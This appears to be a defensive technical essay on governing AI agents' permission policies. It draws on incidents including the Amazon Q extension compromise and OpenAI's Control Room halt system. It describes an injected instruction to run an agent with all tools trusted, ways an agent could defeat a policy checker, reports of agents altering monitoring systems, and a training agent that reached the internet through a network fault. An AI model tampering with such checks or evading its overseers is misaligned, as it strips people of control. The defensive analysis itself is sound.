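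How long a key stayed exposed depended on when its project switched on Gemini. Truffle Security reported the problem on November 21, 2025. Google replied four days later that the keys were working as intended, then reclassified the report as a bug on December 2, after seeing examples from its own websites. It began blocking the exposed keys that month. Gemini started rejecting all unrestricted keys on June 19, 2026, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026). Google also scheduled Gemini to stop accepting any old-style keys in September 2026. The replacement keys work only with Gemini by default, and each belongs to an account whose permissions the customer can set.

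The exposure is well established, since the researchers tested the keys and Google accepted the finding, but the losses are less certain. In February 2026 it wasn't known whether anybody had exploited the problem, although The Hacker News mentions a Reddit user who claimed $82,314 in charges over two days, on an account that normally cost $180 a month. Truffle Security later heard from a small business with a $10,000 bill and a developer who described one of $1 million. The owners reported these charges themselves, and their reports don't show that the stolen keys were originally harmless, since leaking a key created for Gemini can lead to the same bill.

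To catch this widening, a checker has to list what every key in the project can do, enable the new service in a test copy of the project, and list what the keys can do there. A rule against unrestricted keys would have been simpler and prevented most of the problem. Google's console now requires at least one restriction when somebody creates a key.

### A Microsoft storage link that was good until 2051

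Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub with a link to download them. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which gives anyone who has the link access to files in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Whoever creates the token chooses which files it covers, what people can do with them and when it expires.

Microsoft AI researchers shared a token so that people could download models, but it allowed full control of a whole storage account, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Anyone with the token could read, overwrite or delete 38 terabytes of private data. The data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

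The link first appeared in July 2020 and stopped working on June 24, 2023, two days after Wiz, a cloud security company, found it in a scan of the internet and reported it. The original token was due to expire on October 5, 2021. On October 6, somebody replaced the date with one thirty years later. This edit widened access, and a comparison that treated the date as part of each request would have flagged it, because the new version permitted a download in 2022 and the old one didn't. An approver who saw the thirty-year extension might then have looked at the rest of the token. Wiz gives only the expiry date of the first version, so it isn't clear whether that version also covered the whole account.

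Perhaps nobody approved the token. The creator's browser signs this type of token, so Azure has no record of it, and an administrator looking at the account would have seen a private account. Canceling the token requires changing the account's main key, which also cancels every other token signed with that key.

Microsoft (2023) found that no customer data was exposed and that the mistake put no other internal services at risk. Neither company reports that anybody except Wiz used the link to reach private files. Others may have done so without being recorded, because Azure logs the use of these tokens only if somebody has turned on logging for the account, and Microsoft doesn't say whether it had. The link also gave write access to the model files. These were in a format that can contain program code, so an attacker could have replaced them with versions that ran malicious code on the computers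 of people who downloaded them.

Microsoft regularly scans its public code for credentials, and the scanner had found this link, but the finding was wrongly labeled a false positive. Microsoft says it has fixed the cause but does not say whether a person or a program applied the label. It has also extended GitHub's scan of public code to flag any SAS token that has excessive permissions or expires too far in the future. Microsoft recommends that these tokens last an hour or less.

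### The build token behind the Amazon Q attack

AWS's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, has an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. Version 1.84.0 of the extension, which AWS released on July 17, 2025, contained an attacker's code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token used by CodeBuild, the AWS service that compiles and tests the extension. CodeBuild needs a token to fetch the extension's source code, but this one also allowed changes to it.

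AWS (2025) explains in a companion notice how an outsider could obtain a token like this. Anybody may propose a change to a public project, and CodeBuild could be set to build each proposal automatically. The build runs code from the proposal on a machine that holds the token in memory, so that code can search for the token and take it. Someone allowed only to propose changes could therefore gain permission to make them. Shevrin and Margalit search for this kind of chain, but their model covers roles and policies, not build machines.

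The token let the attacker commit the malicious code directly, and the release process picked it up automatically, so nobody at AWS had to approve it. Tests were also unlikely to catch it. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, which is based on public GitHub records, reports that the malicious step ran only in production builds. The attacker added that step on July 13, and AWS released a clean version on July 19, about 31 hours after the bad one. AWS says it found the faulty token while investigating a weakness in CodeBuild that academic researchers had reported. It doesn't say how long the token had had write access.

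The attacker's code was meant to start the Amazon Q agent with every tool trusted and no prompts, then give it malicious instructions. During that session, every call that normally needs a person's approval would have run without it. Comparing permission files would not have revealed this, because the attacker set those options in the command that starts the agent. An enforcement point outside the agent would still have applied its own rules.

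The attack failed because of a mistake in the attacker's code. According to AWS, the mistake stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. Wiz's *CodeBreach* says the code did run on users' machines but didn't do what the attacker intended. Neither reports any damage.

If the token had write permission from the start, comparing permissions before and after each change would not have flagged it. A fixed limit on the permissions of build tokens would have caught it. AWS now advises customers to revoke write permission unless it is absolutely necessary.

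### A CodeBuild filter with two characters missing

CodeBuild users can limit whose proposals start a build by listing the account numbers of trusted GitHub users. CodeBuild treats the list as a text pattern, and unless the pattern marks where a number begins and ends, it matches any longer number that contains an approved one. Four of AWS's public code repositories had such a list, and Wiz's researchers at first thought this made them safe.

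If the only trusted account is number 123456, the pattern `123456` also matches account 201234567, which contains that number. Changing the pattern to `^123456$` limits it to the exact number. GitHub numbers its accounts in order, so new, longer numbers regularly contain old, shorter ones. Wiz estimated that this happens about every five days for any given six-digit number.

The researchers obtained an account with a suitable number and used it to start a build in the repository for AWS's JavaScript toolkit. They took a token from that build that let them make themselves administrators of the repository. AWS had added protection for tokens in memory after the Amazon Q attack, but it had overlooked one of the programs that held them.

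Wiz reported the problem on August 25, 2025, and AWS corrected the filters two days later. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) says that its logs showed no sign of anyone else exploiting the filters, and that the researchers added no harmful code. The damage could have been large, since Wiz found the toolkit in 66% of cloud environments and AWS's web console uses it. Neither company says who wrote or approved the patterns, or how long they had been in use.

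A solver could have found the mistake before anyone used the filter. If $M(x)$ means that the pattern accepts account number $x$, and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the trusted accounts, the operator asks for a number that satisfies

$$M(x) \land x \ne a_1 \land \dots \land x \ne a_n.$$

For the pattern `123456`, one witness is 1234560. With the correct pattern there is none.

Comparing versions could also have revealed the problem the next time somebody edited the filter. Suppose the team adds a new maintainer whose account number is 654321. If the approver excludes that number from the comparison, as with the agreed refund limit in the earlier example, the comparison still shows that account 7654321 can now start builds. The pattern is therefore too loose for the new maintainer, and probably for all the others.

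### Capital One's firewall role

The theft from Capital One in March 2019 affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to Capital One. An FBI agent, Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, describes how it worked. A misconfigured firewall let an outsider's commands reach one of the bank's servers. Those commands obtained credentials for a role with "WAF" in its name, an abbreviation that usually means "web application firewall". The role could list more than 700 storage folders and copy files from some of them, including credit card applications. (Hu and colleagues' version of the attack has two roles, but the complaint describes only one.)

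A firewall has no obvious need to read credit card applications. AWS's chief security officer wrote that the bank's permissions were "likely broader than intended", in a letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. AWS had an interest in saying so, because two senators were blaming the company for the breach. But the complaint supports the claim, since it describes a role that didn't normally list storage folders.

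None of these accounts says who set the role's permissions or when, and none mentions an edit that widened them. If the role had those permissions from the start, comparing versions would have missed the problem, just as it would miss the support agent's access to the `medical` folder.

Capital One's failure went beyond one role. The US regulator of national banks fined the bank $80 million for moving to the cloud without effectively assessing the risks and for not correcting the problems in time (OCC, 2020). The bank's internal audit had also missed "numerous weaknesses" in how it managed its cloud systems, according to the Associated Press (*Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach*, 2020).

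Capital One learned of the theft from a stranger's email on July 17, 2019, almost four months after it happened. The sender had noticed a public GitHub file that contained the intruder's commands and a list of the bank's folders. The stolen data included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance numbers. The government has said it believes it recovered the data and has no evidence that anyone used it for fraud.

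The bank's own logs recorded an earlier warning sign on March 22, when the firewall role listed the storage folders several times. An alarm for this unusual behavior could have gone off that day, though perhaps too late to stop the copying, which began the same day. A fixed rule barring firewall roles from reading customer files would have prevented the copying, even with the firewall misconfigured.

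### Mistakes that outsiders don't see

Outsiders helped uncover all six problems, often because part of the evidence was public. They could read AWS's support policy, the keys on websites, Microsoft's link, the CodeBuild settings and the file with Capital One's folder names. An organisation's rules for its AI agents are usually private, so outsiders would have much less to find. User complaints wouldn't help much either, although customers noticed immediately when a faulty policy update caused the Google Cloud outage of June 2025.

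None of the six incidents is a confirmed case of someone accidentally giving an AI agent more access by editing its permission rules. The attack on Amazon Q comes closest, but it was deliberate and didn't work. In June 2026 AWS disclosed another flaw in the software behind Amazon Q, which could let a project's configuration files run commands automatically once the user trusted the project. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes this as a vulnerability, so it isn't evidence that an agent actually gained access. Accidental cases may be common, since an operator who finds and reverses such an edit has little reason to publish a report.

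Case reports also can't show how often edits widen access by mistake, because they leave out edits that went well and mistakes that reviewers caught. Truffle Security's 2,863 keys don't provide a rate, because enabling Gemini once can affect several keys, and many projects have no key on a public page. AWS's managed policies would be a better source, because someone could compare every pair of successive versions in the public archive and count the edits that added access to stored data. Only AWS could say which of those edits were mistakes and how many other mistakes it caught before release.

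### Which checks would have flagged the six cases

The table applies four checks to each case, including a map of the effective authority of every person, program and key.

| Case | Compare old and new versions | Map effective authority | Apply a fixed limit | Watch the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS support policy (2021) | Yes | No, if the support systems couldn't read files | Yes, if support may not read customers' files | No, because nobody used the permission |
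| Google keys and Gemini (reported 2025) | No, the keys' settings stayed the same | Yes, if repeated when Gemini is switched on | Yes, if every key must name its services | Only after somebody misuses a key |
| Microsoft storage link (2020–2023) | Only the new expiry date | Only if the map includes SAS links | Yes, and a scanner did flag it | Only if logging was on and somebody used the link |
| Amazon Q build token (2025) | No known edit to compare | Yes, if the map includes build machines | Yes, if build tokens may not write | Only after the attacker used the token |
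| CodeBuild filters (2025) | Only when somebody adds an account | Yes, if the map treats the filter as a pattern | Yes, if only listed accounts may start builds | Only after an unlisted account starts a build |
| Capital One role (2019) | No known edit to compare | Yes | Yes, if firewall roles may not read customer files | Yes, on the day of the theft |

Fixed limits look best in the table partly because the right rule is easy to write after an incident. Nobody putting a map on a website in 2020 would have thought to forbid the map's key from using a language model. More general limits need less foresight. A rule limiting every key to a list of named services would have protected the map key without mentioning Gemini, and a rule denying build tokens write access doesn't require guessing how somebody might steal one.

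Comparing versions catches fewer of these cases, but it would have flagged the AWS edit and the thirty-year extension of Microsoft's link without needing a rule about stored files or expiry dates. Someone would still have had to act on the result. Microsoft's scanner had found the link, but the link stayed open.

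## Who controls the policy store, the checker and the logs

A check on policy edits works only if the party proposing the edits can't change the check. Suppose the support agent's account can write to the saved copy of the old policy. The agent could shorten `payroll*` to `payroll` there first, then propose the same edit to the live policy. The comparison would find no difference and the edit would pass, however good the solver is.

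In general, the checker compares a proposal $P'$ with a reference version $R$ by looking for a call that satisfies $F_{P'} \land \lnot F_R$. Anyone who can replace $R$ with $P'$ turns this into $F_{P'} \land \lnot F_{P'}$, which no call can satisfy. The solver's proof is then correct, but it doesn't show whether $P'$ allows calls that the original $R$ denied. The proofs about Cedar don't help here either, because they cover how Cedar applies rules, not who chose them.

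### The chain behind the support agent's policy

An edit to the support agent's policy goes through several programs and files before it affects a refund or an export:

```
proposed edit -> checker -> approval -> policy store -> enforcement point -> tool
                    ^                                          |
                    |                                          v
            reference version                                 log
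```

The table shows one sensible way to divide the right to change each part.

| Part of the chain | Who should be able to change it | What anyone else could do with write access |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed edit | The support team and the agent | Nothing, until somebody approves the edit |
| Reference version | The release program, after an approval | Make a widening look like no change |
| Checker and its settings | The platform team | Turn a failed check into a warning |
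| List of approvers | The security team | Add themselves |
| Policy store | The release program | Skip the check and the approval |
| Enforcement point's settings | The platform team | Make it read a different policy |
| Log | The enforcement point, which can only add entries | Delete the record of an export |

The agent should have write access only to the policy store, not to the checker or the logs. Separate job titles don't guarantee this, because an administrator of the underlying cloud account can often change all three. An agent running under that administrator's account can change them too.

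The file that defines the check is easy to overlook. On GitHub, automatic checks usually run from the version of this file in the pull request itself, so the "Tidy export rules" pull request could also change the file to make the comparison always succeed. The platform team can prevent this by keeping the file in a separate repository or by requiring its own approval for any change to the file.

Microsoft recommends separating the identity that configures an agent from the one it runs under, which also keeps a hijacked agent from rewriting its policy.

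### Two approvers and named owners

Code-hosting services can require approval from somebody other than the author, which stops one careless or dishonest employee from widening a policy alone. But an employee can ask a coding agent to write an edit and open the pull request under the agent's own account, then approve it, so the record shows two accounts even though only one person was involved. GitHub addresses this for its own coding agent by not letting the person who assigned the task give the required approval. Operators of other agents may have to add such a rule themselves.

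The approval also has to apply to one exact version. Otherwise the author can get approval for a harmless edit and then add the payroll change. GitHub can cancel approvals whenever a proposal changes, but an administrator has to turn that setting on.

A second reader may add less protection than it seems. In the PolicySummarizer experiment, 12 of 41 readers missed a problem. At that rate, two readers working independently would both miss it about 9% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because an edit that is hard for one reader is likely to be hard for the other. Showing one approver a witness may well help more than adding another approver who sees only the text.

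Naming owners for each policy file can send edits to someone who understands them. GitHub lets a team list the owners of each file and require an owner's approval for changes. But if the support manager and the security team both own the support agent's policy file, approval from either is enough, so the manager could approve the payroll edit alone. Putting the refund and export rules in separate files, each with its own owner, avoids this. The list of owners also needs an owner, and someone has to update it when files move or people leave.

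### Protected settings and signed policies

Some programs have settings that only an administrator can change. In Claude Code, for example, a company can install managed settings that take priority over those of users and projects. A plugin or an agent running under an ordinary account cannot override them. They offer little protection if the agent has administrator rights on the machine, because it may then be able to edit the managed settings file.

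Signatures protect a policy between approval and use. The release program signs each approved version with a private key, and the enforcement point rejects any version without a valid signature. Someone who breaks into the policy store can then delete the policy but can't replace it with one they wrote. Open Policy Agent supports signed policies.

This fails if an attacker can use the key. A build machine that holds the key and also runs code proposed by outsiders has the same weakness that exposed the Amazon Q build token.

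Signatures on old policies stay valid, as they do on old tool definitions. If last year's support policy had no rule restricting payroll access, anyone with write access to the store could restore that policy and remove the restriction. To prevent this, the enforcement point can record the highest version number it has accepted and reject any policy with a lower one. To undo a bad edit, a team then signs the old rules again under a new version number.

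### Logs that are hard to rewrite

An investigator who finds that the agent exported `payroll-2026` needs to know which edit allowed it. Microsoft suggests recording the policy version with each decision, along with the agent, the user and the resource. The investigator can then use the version number to find the pull request and the people who approved it.

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each new entry $e_i$ gets a hash that also depends on the previous entry's hash:

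$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

If somebody deletes the record of the export from the middle of the log, the hashes after it no longer match. But anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the hashes, so the operator has to send the latest hash regularly to a system with different administrators. If this happens once an hour, an intruder has up to an hour to remove recent entries unnoticed.

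The chain can't reveal calls that nobody recorded. To reduce such gaps, the enforcement point can write the log entry before it runs the tool, and refuse the call if the write fails. Calls that bypass the enforcement point still leave no trace in the log, so the operator should sometimes compare it with the records of the payment company or the file store. Somebody also has to read the logs, as the Capital One theft showed.

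### Emergency access that expires

Sometimes an agent needs more access while the usual approvers are asleep. If the normal process takes two days, staff may resort to a workaround that lasts for years. An emergency process can instead let one engineer grant a specific permission for an hour, with immediate notice to the owners and a mandatory review the next day.

Building the expiry into the credential is better than relying on a cleanup program, which may not run. Renewals need the same approval as new grants, as the thirty-year extension of Microsoft's storage link shows. Emergency access shouldn't include the right to edit rules or create credentials, because its holder could set up permanent access before it expires.

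Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose making all of an agent's access beyond a small baseline temporary. The agent's owner sets an outer limit, and the organisation's security team sets combinations of access that no agent may have. Within those limits, the agent pays for extra access from a budget that refills over time. The price rises with the power of the access, with repeated requests and with how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. For that last part they use the multiplier

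$$s = \frac{1}{1-\phi},$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the combination that is already present. One of their forbidden combinations consists of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. With one of the three present the multiplier is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system refuses any request that would add the third.

The system keeps counting sensitive data as present after the permission to read it expires, because the agent may still have the data in its context. If the support agent reads a payroll file at two o'clock and loses access at three, it can still put a salary in a ticket reply at four. Ending any emergency access therefore has to include ending the session and discarding what the agent read.

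This design has no experimental results yet, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well it would work. As in the table above, they trust the program that issues credentials, the policy store and an append-only log, and treat the agent, its tool servers and any model that advises on access as potentially hostile. They assume owners are honest but fallible, so an operator who worries about a dishonest owner still needs a second approver. If an agent repeatedly requests the same access, the owner can approve a permanent change to its baseline.

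### Agents that propose changes to their own policy

An agent that has just run into a rule is well placed to suggest a change to it. Keycard's *Control Tool Calls* describes the company's access-control product for agents, which checks each of Claude Code's tool calls against a Cedar policy and lets Claude Code propose edits to that policy. In its example, the policy blocks the agent from deleting a dashboard in a monitoring service, and the user asks the agent to allow deletions with a confirmation prompt. The agent proposes an edit that removes the deletion from a deny rule and adds an allow rule marked `@itl("prompt")`, which makes the program ask the user before each deletion.

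The user sees the changed text of the policy and approves it. Keycard reads the policy file on every call, so the edit takes effect on the next call. When the agent tries the deletion again, the user sees a prompt with the exact command and a description taken from the policy. If the agent wrote that description as part of its edit, the user is judging the deletion partly by the agent's own account of it. The user therefore needs to review the description as carefully as the rule when approving the edit.

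Comparing the two versions with Cedar's tools would flag this edit but could miss a more dangerous one, the removal of the `@itl` mark. Without the mark, the agent could delete dashboards without asking. Cedar ignores annotations such as `@itl` when it decides a request, so the comparison would report the versions before and after the removal as equivalent. An operator can catch this by running the comparison again with the marked allow rules left out of both versions. The rule that lost its mark would then appear only in the new version, and the comparison would report it as a widening of permissions.

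The same person requests and approves the edit here. That may be fine for a developer's own project, but it is too weak a control for an agent that handles a company's refunds. Keycard lists a feature as "coming soon" that would let an organisation enforce a default policy which its users could only narrow. This would work like the fixed upper limits in earlier sections.

Approval of policy changes has to happen somewhere the agent can't reach. Companies have reported agents disrupting or changing the settings of systems that monitored or evaluated them, as in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026). A more ordinary problem is that people approve most requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably reasonable, so the figure doesn't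 show how often users made a mistake. Still, a request to edit the policy should look different from other prompts.

### When the checker itself fails

If the program that compares policy versions stops working, edits can wait until somebody fixes it. A failure of the enforcement point is harder to handle because the agent is in the middle of its work. Refusing every call is safe for payroll exports, but it also stops replies to customers.

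The Google Cloud outage of June 2025 shows how much can depend on such a program. Google's Service Control checks requests to its cloud services against policies such as usage quotas. Google had released new Service Control code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual release never tested it, according to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025). On June 12, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. The database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began to crash repeatedly in every region.

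GitLab, a Google customer, reports in its *Incident Review* that its own disruption began at 17:50 UTC, five minutes after the policy change, and lasted almost three hours. GitLab rated the incident "Severity 1".

Google concluded that it would have caught the fault in testing if it had put the new code behind a feature flag, according to the copy of its report that Ventrata posted for its customers. A feature flag is a switch that would have let engineers turn the code on gradually, starting with Google's internal projects. Google had released the code in stages, but not the policy data that triggered it.

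A crash caused the outage, not an overly strict rule, so the outage isn't evidence against comparing policies. It does show that an operator should release policy edits in stages, including edits that only narrow permissions, because the program that loads an edit can crash even when a solver has proved that the edit permits nothing new.

Some changes can't wait for a staged release. If the agent is sending payroll files to a stranger, the operator has to stop it everywhere at once. It helps to have a separate switch that only stops the agent, and to test it regularly. Google's engineers had built a "red-button" that could turn off the faulty part of Service Control.

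In its report, Google also promised to redesign Service Control so that requests still go through when one of its checks fails. That makes sense for quotas, where a missed check usually means a little extra computing, but it would be a bad rule for payroll exports. The operator of the support agent could set the rule separately for each tool, so that during a failure the agent keeps reading tickets under the last signed policy but can't issue refunds or export files. However, if each saved copy of the policy stays valid for five minutes, a permission that the operator withdraws can keep working for up to that long.

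### How OpenAI reviews and halts its models

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company controls its most advanced models from training to release, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) covers the arrangements in detail. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

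When OpenAI moves a model from research to staff use, the model's access widens greatly. During training, models have no internet connection. Once staff use a model, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. At this stage, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's own behavior, automatic filters and monitoring.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company built to stop a model during research. It works like an enforcement point with a single rule. When a monitor finds a problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the program that runs the model checks whether somebody has stopped the job and, if so, rejects the request. The check doesn't depend on the researchers' own programs, so it works even if a job has no stop function.

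A halt takes up to 35 seconds because the program briefly saves recent permissions. If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the program refuses all requests that depend on it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026). An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore stop itself.

The 35 seconds begin only once a person or the monitoring system decides to stop the job. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. A faster switch would not have shortened the time people spent deciding. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

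These are the company's own descriptions, and parts of the system are unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It calls a full safety case, meaning a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, an "aspirational" goal.

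### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalog of security controls called SP 800-53. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies choose to. It predates today's agents, but several of its controls apply to them directly.

| NIST control | What it asks for | How it applies to the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Change control and impact analysis (CM-3, CM-4) | Assess the security effects of a change before approving it, and keep records | Compare the two versions before approving the shortened payroll rule |
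| Access restrictions for change (CM-5) | Define and enforce who can change the system | Keep the agent's account out of the policy store |
| Separation of duties (AC-5) | Divide sensitive duties among different people | Don't let the person who edits export rules also manage the log |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Give users, and programs acting for them, only the access their tasks require | Limit exports to the folders that support work needs |

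Approval by two people is an optional addition to CM-5. The catalog doesn't specify how to do an impact analysis, so a manager who reads the text comparison could arguably satisfy CM-4 and still miss the payroll edit. A semantic comparison would be much stronger evidence that somebody had assessed the change.

NIST has started to consider agents specifically. In February 2026 its cybersecurity center published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of software and AI agents. The center asks how to define least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how to update an agent's authorization when it gains new tools, and how to keep logs of its actions that nobody can alter. The center invites comments on a possible project, and the paper sets no requirements.

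Adding a tool to an AI system might also count as a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act. This is a change made after the system is on the market or in use that its provider didn't plan for in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. If a high-risk system changes in this way, the provider has to assess it again. A customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

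The support agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so adding `tickets.delete` wouldn't be a substantial modification under the Act. High-risk uses include recruitment, though. Suppose an agent ranks job applicants for a recruiter to review, and an edit adds a tool that sends rejections without the recruiter. That edit could well be a substantial modification, because it removes human oversight, which the Act requires. Adding a tool that looks up the office address almost certainly wouldn't be, even though it also widens the agent's permissions. Disabling the agent's logging doesn't widen its permissions, but it could be a substantial modification because the Act also requires logs.

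Providers can use the original assessment to plan for some later changes. One way might be to include a fixed reference policy, so that new tools within its limits count as foreseen. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, with December 2027 as the latest start date for uses such as recruitment.

### Surveys of organisations that use agents

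Surveys suggest that many organisations have given AI more authority without being able to trace how it uses that authority. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said their organisation now lets AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, which is more useful when investigating an unexpected export.

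The security company Illumio published the survey, which covered ten markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Illumio sells software that limits what systems can connect to, so it benefits if the results worry companies. The answers are also respondents' impressions of their own organisations, not measurements.

In the survey, 26% of respondents were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access without supervision, which means it would administer permissions as well as use them. Only 25% named an explicit definition of an agent's permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that companies put off restricting a new agent until they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes". If he is right, many agents start with a policy that is too broad.

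Another survey, of 3,600 decision-makers, supports this. More than half said their AI can act on its own, and 87% reported a gap in how they approve and control it (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

There are also signs of more caution. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August, 56% allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. The fall may partly reflect differences in who answered each survey. More than half of the organisations surveyed in August still accepted, or planned to accept, some changes that no person had reviewed.
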